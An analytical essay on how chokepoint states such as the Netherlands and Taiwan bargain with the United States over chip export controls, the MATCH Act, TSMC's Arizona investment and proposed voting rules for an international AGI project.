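The Netherlands waited six months before signing and is not known to have won any concession by doing so. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) said it signed because of the need for economic security in "a geopolitically turbulent world", and it expected more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position. The Commission gave similar reasons. Any other signatory could hope for the same benefits, so they are not evidence that the Netherlands gained anything by waiting.

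Waiting may have helped the Dutch avoid signing alone. In the DUV talks, ministers had failed to bring in the European Union, but this time the Commission signed at almost the same moment. A joint move gives China less reason to single out the Netherlands for retaliation. The link between the Dutch delay and the Commission's signature is an inference from the dates, and the Commission may have been planning to sign anyway.

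The Dutch did want something from Congress in return. According to Darroch, the government hoped its signature would reassure lawmakers that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions. Three weeks later, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills were set to go into the Senate's annual defence bill.

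A contingent agreement might have protected the Dutch, but nobody in the administration could have guaranteed one. The State Department, which runs Pax Silica, cannot withdraw a bill from Congress. A chokepoint state can therefore satisfy the convening country's diplomats and still face the same threat from that country's legislature.

Japan gained no more from signing early, because the bill's deadline applies to any allied country that makes the relevant equipment, whether or not it belongs to Pax Silica. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies that could lose sales along with ASML. South Korea fares better because the bill exempts existing plants in China owned by companies based elsewhere, including those of Samsung and SK hynix. But that exemption depends on who owns a plant, not on membership in Pax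 Silica.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The bill's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. In the form that Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced on 2 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) has four main steps:

1. Within 60 days, American agencies list the chipmaking machines that China cannot yet produce in volume at comparable quality, along with the Chinese plants that warrant tighter controls.
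2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask the allies that make such machines to stop selling them to China and to stop servicing equipment at the listed plants.
3. After 150 days, the United States tightens the controls on its own machines and tells Congress which allies have not followed.
4. It then claims jurisdiction over those allies' machines, applies its own restrictions to them, and refuses licences to service equipment at the listed plants.

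The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps to comply. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the original deadline would fall at the end of May 2027.

The bill extends the legal connection that Washington used in 2023. It would apply to a machine with any American content, or with chips presumed to be designed or made with American technology. Few modern machines would be exempt. The bill also covers every DUV immersion machine regardless of its overlay, which would remove the narrow limits that Dutch ministers had argued for in the earlier talks.

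Chinese companies bought many DUV machines before the controls tightened. A ban on sales does not affect those machines, but the servicing rule would, because they need regular maintenance to keep working. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so ASML could not avoid the rule by advising Chinese customers from Europe.

Congress has produced several versions of the MATCH Act. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, calls an agreement that uses "positive incentives" the best path to alignment. Before acting against an ally, the agencies would also have to certify that diplomacy with it had failed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner prepared for a committee meeting on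 22 April, would give allies more time. It would also require a licence for servicing, but applications would not be refused automatically. The committee advanced the bill that day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

| | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April | Version reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
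| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence refused | Licence refused | Licence required | American permission required |

The last column comes from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, in which Faisal (2026) reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule. Darroch, writing three days later, still described a ban on servicing. Faisal's account is probably right because it is more specific and agrees with the April substitute. The softened rule would still let Washington refuse any particular application.

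The softer rule benefited ASML, but it is hard to credit Dutch diplomacy with it. Baumgartner's text already included the change less than three weeks after he introduced the bill, and two months before the Netherlands signed Pax Silica. American toolmakers, which also service machines in China, had the same interest in a softer rule.

The sponsors mainly argue that China should not be able to buy machines it cannot build. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* applies this to machines from American partners as well as from the United States. The sponsors also make a commercial argument that if American companies have to give up Chinese customers while foreign companies keep theirs, the controls hurt American companies and China still gets its machines. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the goal as closing gaps that leave American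 producers at a disadvantage. The House substitute bars the Commerce Department from extending the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over competitors in allied countries.

### Why refusing would pay less

In the earlier talks, the Dutch government could refuse a request and let ASML keep selling until Washington found a way around the refusal. The MATCH Act would set in advance what happens after a refusal, and Nash's rule shows how much that changes the outcome of the bargaining.

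Suppose tighter controls on DUV machines, enforced with Dutch help, are worth 50 to the United States, and the sales they would stop are worth 20 to the Netherlands. If ASML can keep selling after a refusal, an agreement makes the two sides better off by a combined 30. Washington has to compensate the Netherlands for the lost 20 and give it half of the 30, so its concessions are worth 35.

Suppose the United States will impose the controls by itself if the Netherlands refuses. ASML loses the sales either way, and the United States gets most of what it wants without an agreement. The two sides can then bargain only over the extra value of Dutch cooperation.

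| What happens if the Netherlands refuses | Concessions to the Netherlands | Left for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| ASML keeps selling | 35 | 15 |
| American controls, worth 20 to Washington | 15 | 35 |
| American controls, worth 35 to Washington | 7.5 | 42.5 |

In the last two rows, the Netherlands agrees to a deal that leaves it with less than its initial 20. Its remaining leverage depends on how much Dutch enforcement would improve the controls, and that improvement is worth much less than a right to keep selling.

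The bill would also make the threat more believable, because a legislature can commit its government more firmly than a minister can. Concern for its alliances had restrained the Biden administration, but under the MATCH Act the Commerce Department would have to act once the deadline and any extension had passed, regardless of the administration's views on the Netherlands.

The same deadline applies to every supplier, so neither the Netherlands nor Japan would gain by waiting for the other to sign first. Extending the talks would not help them either, because each day would bring them closer to controls they did not negotiate.

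An ally that adopted its own controls could regain authority over licensing, as the Dutch did in 2024. If it later weakened those controls, another provision would require the United States to reimpose its own within 60 days. The House substitute counts lax licensing as weakening, so a government that kept its rule but approved the sales anyway would also trigger US controls. This would remove much of a licensing state's ability to hold out again over each shipment, but the House versions would expire after five years.

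### The Dutch campaign against the bill

The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Darroch reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of the bill. If China's share would otherwise have stayed at 20 per cent, that cut equals about half of ASML's sales there.

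In November the Dutch government rejected the bill. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry as saying that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government was also worried about the economic risk to ASML.

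Sjoerdsma had said earlier that month that talks with the Americans were going well. But a controversy over Nvidia and the possible smuggling of its chips to China strengthened support for all three export-control bills. This weakened the Dutch position, although the Dutch had no part in the controversy.

The Dutch parliament wrote directly to American lawmakers in early December. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) summarises its argument that the United States risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had made a similar case in October, saying that limiting sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster.

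Dassen may well be right, since Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to earlier semiconductor controls with more research. But his argument applies equally to controls the Dutch adopt themselves, so it gives Washington a reason to want less restriction without showing that it should leave the decision to The Hague. The sovereignty argument supports leaving the decision to The Hague but not loosening the controls, because it would hold even if they worked perfectly.

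Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" while speaking beside President Emmanuel Macron of France, and then announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. On 7 December, Sjoerdsma was preparing for two days of lobbying the administration and members of Congress in Washington. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," he said.

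The Dutch had more European support than in the DUV talks, perhaps partly because the bill is broader. The House substitute lists optics, lasers and DUV light sources as examples of components that agencies should consider controlling, so it could affect Germany's suppliers as well as ASML. A narrower bill would leave the Netherlands with fewer countries that have a reason to support it.

The Dutch have tried to persuade enough American politicians that the MATCH Act would harm American interests. The government is not known to have threatened to withhold EUV machines, its strongest chokepoint. Such a threat would be no more credible than in the earlier talks, and it would undermine the Netherlands' attempt, by joining Pax Silica, to show that it was a reliable partner.

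### An unfinished bill

The campaign may have been well timed. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the defence bill. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than one that must pass alone.

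By 8 December, however, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was saying the MATCH Act was too broad and needed amending, according to IO+. If Congress could not amend it in time, he said, the bill might have to wait until 2027. Congress had not voted on it. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who sponsors one of the other bills, opposed any delay. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports a survey, released for the conference where he spoke, in which 57 per cent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced American AI chips to China. The result suggests that voters would not punish Congress for being strict, although the question did not concern Dutch machines.

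A delay would give the Netherlands more than a few extra weeks of sales. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the MATCH Act. They would probably find support, because members of both parties back it, but opponents would get another chance to change the text, and the 150 days would start later.

A similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, also provides a precedent for removing a measure at a late stage. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to take it out of the defence package. The Trump administration has also loosened some limits on chip sales to China, including for Nvidia's H200 processors. A foreign government therefore has some reason to lobby the White House as well as Congress, although the administration might help an American company and do nothing for ASML.

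### Punishing a supplier or paying for a substitute

The MATCH Act would reduce Dutch leverage by making refusal less attractive. A convener can also reduce a supplier's leverage by paying for a substitute. Both approaches have drawbacks for the convener, and they suit different coalitions.

Punishment is quick and needs little public money, but it reduces goodwill. The United States would be overruling Dutch export policy while asking the Netherlands to cooperate within Pax Silica, and the next Dutch government might be less willing to share information or enforce rules strictly. Penalties also encourage foreign companies to design products without American parts. China may respond too, and its embassy in Washington warned in July against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

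American companies would bear some of the cost directly, because every version of the bill tightens controls on American machines whether or not allies follow. If the allies resist and the United States enforces its controls poorly abroad, American toolmakers could lose Chinese customers to the companies the bill is meant to restrain.

Developing a substitute for ASML's EUV machines takes much longer. In December 2025, the Commerce Department announced a preliminary agreement to provide up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines. The light source would compete with the one that ASML's subsidiary builds in San Diego, but manufacturers would still need the rest of ASML's machine. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to build a complete alternative using X-rays. Its funding is mostly private, with some from In-Q-Tel, which invests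 for American intelligence agencies.

The sums are small for the task. ASML spent €4.3 billion on research and development in 2024, so $150 million would cover less than two weeks of that spending. EUV machines also took more than twenty years to develop before chipmakers could use them in mass production.

Even a partial substitute for ASML's machines would help the United States in a joint AI project. In the example with three indispensable states, an American machine that let the project achieve a tenth of its value without ASML would lower the Dutch share from 33.3 per cent to 30, and the United States and Taiwan would each gain half of the difference.

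In an export-control alliance, the same investment would achieve almost nothing, because ASML could still sell to China. This helps explain why Congress has turned to penalties to stop ASML from selling DUV machines there, and has left the search for a replacement to a few start-ups working on EUV and X-rays.

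## Taiwan's terms with the United States

The Netherlands negotiated over ASML with the protection of NATO membership, which Taiwan lacks. China claims the island, and the United States, Taiwan's main arms supplier, has no treaty obligation to defend it. Taiwan's chokepoint is comparable to the Dutch one, but in any dispute with the United States over chips, Taiwan would be opposing the country whose help it would need in a war.

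### Two agreements in two months

The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so unofficial offices sign their agreements. The offices signed the first, a memorandum on investment, on 15 January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, promising to repay lenders if the companies default. In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20.

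A broader trade agreement followed in February. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* says the 15 per cent rate includes the ordinary duty on each product rather than being added to it. Taiwan's legislature has to review the agreement before it takes effect.

| Who gives | What | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese companies | At least $250 billion of investment in the United States | Hard once the plants exist |
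| Taiwan | At least $250 billion of credit guarantees | Hard once banks have lent the money |
| Taiwan | Cuts to 99 per cent of its tariff barriers, and easier entry for American cars, medicines and food | Possible, at some political cost |
| Taiwan | Planned purchases of $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment from 2025 to 2029 | Later purchases could stop |
| United States | A tariff of no more than 15 per cent on most goods, and none on generic medicines or aircraft parts | Easy |
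| United States | Duty-free quotas for chips, tied to new American plants | Easy |

Neither fact sheet lists an American promise to defend Taiwan or sell it weapons.

The quotas apply to future chip tariffs under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times.

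Suppose a company builds a plant in the United States for 20,000 wafers a month. During construction it can import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free. Afterwards it can import 30,000 duty-free and make 20,000 at the plant, so the total is still 50,000. To supply all its American customers without paying duties, the company must therefore make 40 per cent of those customers' chips in the United States.

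The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* describes a larger aim, which is to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that goal unrealistic, but her government had accepted a tariff formula that pushes companies towards the smaller one.

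### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC's American plans began in 2020, when it announced a single $12 billion plant in Arizona. Its planned investment had grown to $65 billion by early 2025, and it added $100 billion that March. It added another $100 billion on 16 July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 plants for chipmaking and packaging, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The department credited the July pledge to the January deal, so adding the $265 billion to the $250 billion would count some of the money twice.

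Even the total was disputed. On 4 December, Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab and announced that the company was now investing $365 billion. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been saying $265 billion until Trump corrected him on stage. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, joked that every meeting with the president cost him another $100 billion. According to 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026), the company later told Reuters that it had added nothing since July, but a White House official repeated the higher figure.

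Wei's joke describes the problem of negotiating repeatedly with the same convener. In January Taiwan made concessions in exchange for lower tariffs, but nothing in the deal stops the United States from asking for more.

### What each side would have faced without a deal

Without a deal, Taiwan would still have faced the 20 per cent tariff, as well as chip duties without any quota. Taiwan exported $198 billion of goods to the United States in 2025, so a five-point tariff cut on all of them would have saved about $10 billion a year. The real saving is smaller because the reciprocal tariff exempted many electronic goods, including chips.

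The threat of chip duties mattered more, but imposing them would also have been expensive for the United States. When buyers have no other supplier, they pay most of a tariff themselves. A high duty on TSMC's processors would have raised costs for Nvidia and the American companies building data centres, while TSMC's production lines would have stayed full. Under Nash's rule, a threat in two-party bargaining helps the party making it only if carrying it out would harm the other party more.

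TSMC still gave way, and the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the March 2025 increase largely to the threat of tariffs. A company may concede to a threat that would hurt both sides if it doubts that the president would weigh the harm before acting. TSMC also had commercial reasons to build. In January 2026 it brought forward mass production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that American customers had asked it to move faster. Some of the investment would therefore have happened without a deal, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

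Without an agreement, the United States would have stayed dependent on Taiwan, which China might blockade. It could have paid Intel more or subsidised TSMC beyond the grant of up to $6.6 billion it had already awarded, but either would have taken years and public money.

The United States also supplies Taiwan's weapons, so a Taiwanese government that fought Washington over chips would have had to wonder about its next arms request, even if no American official raised the subject. No evidence shows that American officials linked the two issues in these talks.

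### The silicon shield

Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry protects them. According to this argument, known as the silicon shield, other countries depend so heavily on Taiwan's fabs that they would have to help defend the island. Some versions add that China would not risk destroying an industry it also needs.

The argument that the shield deters China looks weak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Beijing wants unification whatever the economic benefit. Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced designs. A government planning to do without Taiwan's chips has less reason to fear losing them, so the shield depends mostly on Washington.

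The main dispute is whether the Arizona plants weaken Taiwan's leverage. Officials in Taipei fear that the United States will care less about Taiwan once it can make its own chips, and Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the National Science and Technology Council, has said that Taiwan will not let its industry be "hollowed out". The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that large joint investments in AI could tie the two countries more closely, but acknowledges that Washington's forceful approach has damaged Taiwanese trust in the United States.

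Goldstein (2026), a critic of American intervention, agrees that the investment might strengthen the tie, and objects to it for that reason. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, he warns that TSMC's spending may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. He thinks that guarding factories in Taiwan could never justify a war with a nuclear power. The shield works only if American leaders believe Taiwan's chips are worth fighting for, and they might decide that even a severe chip shortage was better than a war.

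Taiwanese critics of relocation tend to leave out another argument for it, which is that American weapons also need chips. If a war cut off the supply from Taiwan, the United States might be unable to keep fighting, and so be less willing to enter it. A few plants in Arizona that could supply the armed forces would make it easier for the United States to defend Taiwan, although a larger number would make it less necessary to do so.

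The effect is hard to judge because relocating chip production might leave Taiwan's protection intact for years and then suddenly remove it, and neither Taipei nor Beijing knows at what point that would happen. As an invented example, suppose the United States puts the burden of defending Taiwan at 90, the harm from losing the island's chips at 100, and its other reasons for helping, such as its credibility with allies, at 40. The reasons to intervene total 140, so it intervenes. If new plants reduce the harm from losing the chips to 70, the total is 110 and it still intervenes. If that harm falls below 50, the total falls below 90 and the United States stays out.

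TSMC's Arizona plants are still a long way from replacing Taiwan. One fab is in volume production, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes its yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. David Feith, a former White House official, said in Taipei in June that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that he was more worried that Taiwan might invest too little in asymmetric defence, meaning weapons that help a small force resist a large one. If he is right, Taiwan would be unwise to rely on its fabs instead of investing in those weapons.

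### Leverage that leaves with the factories

A Taiwanese concession on factories changes who controls the supply in every later negotiation. By contrast, the Dutch government can agree to restrict exports and still bargain over ASML's machines later, because the company still makes them in the Netherlands.

Suppose Taiwan's chips are worth 100 a year to the two sides together, and the plants on American soil could provide 10 of that if relations broke down. Only the remaining 90 depends on agreement, and an even split gives Taiwan 45 a year. If relocation raises what the American plants could provide to 40, only 60 depends on agreement, and Taiwan's half falls to 30. Taiwan thus gives up 15 a year for as long as the plants run, or 150 over a decade, so a tariff cut worth 50 in total would be a poor exchange.

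The United States gains exactly the 15 that Taiwan loses, so in this simple version no price leaves both sides better off. Both can gain if the plants also create something new, such as insurance against an earthquake or a blockade. Otherwise, Taiwan would agree only because refusing would leave it even worse off.

Washington could promise to compensate Taiwan every year but offer less once the plants were running, when Taiwan would be in a weaker position to object. Taiwan should ask for compensation in advance, or move production in small steps and wait to be compensated for each step before taking the next. The quotas are a little like the second method, since they allow duty-free imports while a plant is still under construction.

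But the United States can withdraw the reward faster than a company can move a factory. In July it imposed a 10 per cent duty on some Taiwanese goods under Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) quotes Cheng as saying that the final rate would depend on a separate investigation into excess manufacturing capacity. That investigation ended in November with a proposal to charge 15 per cent, with no other duties on top. Taiwan had already negotiated that rate and had spent much of the year defending it. *美公布產能過剩301調查 擬對台課稅15%不疊加MFN* (郭, 2026) reports that Cheng expected a final decision in early 2027.

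Chip tariffs also remained a threat. Around the start of September, Lutnick said they were coming for companies that did not make chips in the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). In the same report, Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, said of the need to expand abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that."

Growth is one of two things that make the loss of leverage smaller than the example implies. If AI demand doubled the value of the chips to 200 while American plants came to provide 80 of it, Taiwan's half of the remaining 120 would be 60, more than the 45 it started with. This is plausible, since Taiwan's exports to the United States rose by 78 per cent in 2025. Taiwan's cabinet seems to be relying on such growth. *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*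 (Chuang, 2026) reports that the cabinet said it respected the July pledge and would also support new fabs in Taiwan.

The other is research. A plant in Arizona that lost contact with TSMC's engineers in Taiwan could keep making its current chips, but it would struggle to move to the next generation. Cheng has insisted that the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen "first in Taiwan". The word "first" leaves room for production to move later, and some of that move is already planned. TrendForce had relayed that a Taiwanese newspaper expected Arizona to go no further than 1.6-nanometre chips and the 1.4-nanometre generation, A14, to be centred in Taiwan. By December the Arizona plan included A14 as well, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), though the fifth fab had no public production date.

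Taiwan would also lose leverage over time without relocation, because Intel and Samsung are improving and American subsidies would continue without TSMC. It therefore has reason to trade relocation for concessions while the United States still badly needs TSMC. However, TSMC decides where to build, and its interests differ from the government's. The company keeps the Arizona plants, their profits and its exemption from duties, while everybody in Taiwan bears the risk if the silicon shield weakens.

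### Support for Pax Silica without a signature

On 27 January, twelve days after the investment memorandum, Taiwan and the United States issued a joint statement supporting Pax Silica, which Taiwan has not signed. The State Department lists Taiwan as a "Non-Signatory Participant", and Taiwan attended the June summit in Washington in that capacity, as 中央社's *台出席矽盛世峰會 美國務院：台灣是AI革命要角* (2026) reports.

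Taiwan's absence from the signatories looks more like a result of its diplomatic status than a holdout. Beijing tries to keep Taiwan out of international bodies, and some signatories may not want their names beside Taiwan's on a formal document. Taiwan endorsed the principles within weeks of the launch and is not known to have asked for anything in exchange for signing. American officials have hinted that it could sign later, according to the Stimson Center.

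Taiwan might gain more from signing than other members would, because it would get a rare seat among states that mostly do not recognise it. This reverses the usual position of an indispensable supplier, since Taiwan wants to join and the convener can withhold the invitation.

Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung made the opposite case in November, in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan". According to Voice of America's (2026) summary, Lin argued that AI consists of several layers, from energy and chips to models and applications, and that the United States cannot stay ahead of China without an advantage in each. American companies lead in design and research, he argued, but they need Taiwan to manufacture what they invent. Lin (2026) noted in an earlier version, *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, that Taiwan also makes roughly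 90 per cent of the world's AI servers.

Taiwan's dominance in chips and servers supports Lin's claim that Washington needs the island today, but it is weaker evidence of what Taiwan can demand in return. Lin called Taiwan a partner on the same team and did not threaten to withhold anything. Such a threat would be hard to believe, because the United States is both Taiwan's largest export market and its protector, so cutting off chips would hurt Taiwan's exports and its security. Lin's immediate purpose was more defensive. He was answering Trump's repeated charge that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry.

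The State Department replied with general praise for Taiwan and welcomed TSMC's extra $100 billion investment in Arizona, which will make Lin's argument less true over time.

### A good bargain, or the price of belonging

On the favourable reading, Taiwan gave up much less than the headline figures. TSMC will own the plants and sell what they make, so its real cost is the extra expense of building and operating in the United States, where labour and construction cost more. The credit guarantees cost Taiwan money only if borrowers default. The government also publicly rejected the 40 per cent demand, and the United States still kept to the 15 per cent rate in its November proposal. Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States more than doubled in 2025, to $150 billion, which might have brought harsher treatment from a president who regards such surpluses as an emergency.

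The tariff terms fit the less favourable reading better. Washington had imposed the 20 per cent rate, so Taiwan was making concessions to remove part of a penalty. The November proposal also puts Taiwan in the same lowest tier as Japan and South Korea, neither of which has a company like TSMC. If the chokepoint had given Taiwan much leverage over tariffs, Taiwan should have obtained a better rate than they did. The chokepoint may instead have led Washington to ask for more, as some observers say ASML did for the Dutch.

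Taiwan had more influence over the factories. It has kept the newest processes and the research at home for now, and the timetable in Arizona still depends on TSMC. This gives Taiwan an advantage because it can move its engineers slowly while still selling chips.

It is harder to say whether Taiwan also gained US protection. A government that makes concessions for a tariff cut can check customs forms to confirm that it received one, but Taiwan could find out how much US goodwill would help it only if China attacked.

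## Proposals that would give chokepoint states votes or threats

The Netherlands and Taiwan have bargained with Washington over licences, tariffs and factories, but neither has obtained a say in how American companies develop their most advanced AI or who may use it. Some researchers think chokepoint states should ask for one. One proposal would give several of these states votes in a joint AI project. Others would have them threaten to restrict supplies of their machines and chips, together if possible.

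### Nine founders, without Taiwan

The most detailed voting scheme is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the research organisation Forethought. The note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and doesn't plan to take it further, but the scheme is specific enough to calculate each state's power.

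The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have essential chip suppliers. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan and China could both buy shares later. Members would train the most advanced AI models only inside the project or with its permission.

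The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent, or about 1.9 per cent each if they split it equally. Later members could buy 23 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent would go to countries that follow the project's rules.

In the project proposed in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), votes are proportional to equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone even after the project had sold every share. Major decisions, such as what goals to build into a model and when to release it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). The scope is deliberately narrow because, according to the series, the project becomes more feasible if other countries have influence over "only a relatively small number of decisions".

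### What a founder's vote is worth

If only the founders hold votes, the United States has 52 of the 67, or 78 per cent. That is more than two thirds, but the United States still needs five of the other eight founders to agree. If the founders join in random order, the United States is pivotal when it joins sixth or later, which gives it a Shapley–Shubik index of 4/9. The other eight share the remaining 5/9, so each has 5/72, or 6.9 per cent, almost four times its share of the equity.

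By the Banzhaf measure, the Dutch vote would settle about 14 per cent of major decisions and the American vote about 36 per cent.

No chokepoint state could block a major decision alone, and neither could three together. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could if all four refused, because only five founders would then be in favour. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do the same. New Zealand has as much power as the Netherlands because the rule does not depend on what each country makes.

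The four chip states would gain a lot by always voting together. The joint-bargaining paradox, in which indispensable suppliers lose by forming a bloc, does not apply to them because none of the four has a veto to give up.

| Founders | Index if all vote separately | Index if the four chip states vote as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, together | 27.8% | 46.7% |
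| Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together | 27.8% | 6.7% |

Taiwan would do much worse. If other countries bought the whole 23 per cent and the reserved shares carried no votes, there would be 90 votes and a major decision would need 60. The United States and any five other founders would already have 61.4, so a later member's votes could never change the result. Taiwan would therefore have a voting power index of zero, even if it bought a large stake in a project that depended on its fabs.

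### A condition missing from the treaty

Forethought's note ends with a plain-English draft treaty that omits the founders' condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If that means two thirds of the founders' 67 votes, the United States could make every decision alone, including amending the treaty.

The draft doesn't specify whether unsold and reserved shares count towards the total. If they do, two thirds is 66.7 votes and the nine founders have 67 between them, so any founder could block every major decision until other countries bought shares. The Dutch index would then be 1/9. If those shares don't count, it would be zero. Under the rule in the note itself, it is 5/72.

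The note also proposes two physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over the data centres after building AGI. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody could decrypt the weights unless six founders agreed.

Those six would not have to include the United States, so all nine founders would have equal power on this one decision. The safeguard might therefore be worth more to the Netherlands than its vote, provided that the United States, which would host half the computing capacity, couldn't copy the decrypted weights while the project was using them. The draft treaty mentions neither safeguard.

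### Leverage before signing, votes afterwards

If the project could not go ahead without the United States and all four chip states, each of the five would have a Shapley value of 20 per cent while the terms were still open. After signing, each chip state would have an index of 6.9 per cent on major decisions and zero on all others. The two figures are not directly comparable, but a government that signs exchanges the first kind of power for the second.

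A chokepoint state that promises supplies would give up some of its ability to hold out again. Forethought's reasons for the United States to join include guaranteed chip deliveries and a promise that ASML and TSMC will expand production. A chokepoint state that wants the founders' condition or the kill switches should therefore get them into the treaty before it promises any supplies.

The draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Its members would agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The chip states would probably be in a weaker position by then, because an AI that could do nearly all economically useful work could also do much of the engineering needed to replace ASML.

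### Why a threat might be believable

The United States may not want to share control at all, so Forethought lists ways for other countries to put pressure on it. They could stop supplying chips or EUV machines, supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. The list goes as far as cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. Forethought acknowledges that many of these steps are far from anything governments would do today.

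The paper argues that the threats should be taken seriously because the stakes will rise. A government that believed AGI was close, and that another country would control it, might fear losing all power over its own future. Suppose withholding machines would cost the Netherlands 30 in lost sales and American penalties, and would have an even chance of winning access to the technology. The threat is believable only if access is worth more than 60, so the Dutch government would be bluffing if access were worth 10, but carrying out the threat would make sense if it were worth 200.

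Forethought adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little under the project. If sharing major decisions would harm US interests by 5 units and a chip embargo would harm them by 100, the United States should agree to share decisions as soon as it thinks the chance of an embargo is above one in twenty.

The stakes would also rise for Washington, which weakens both arguments. If it thought AGI would determine which country led the world, it would lose much more than 5 by sharing control and would be willing to impose much heavier penalties. In the first example, a penalty that brought the Dutch loss to 120 would make the threat a bluff again, even with access worth 200.

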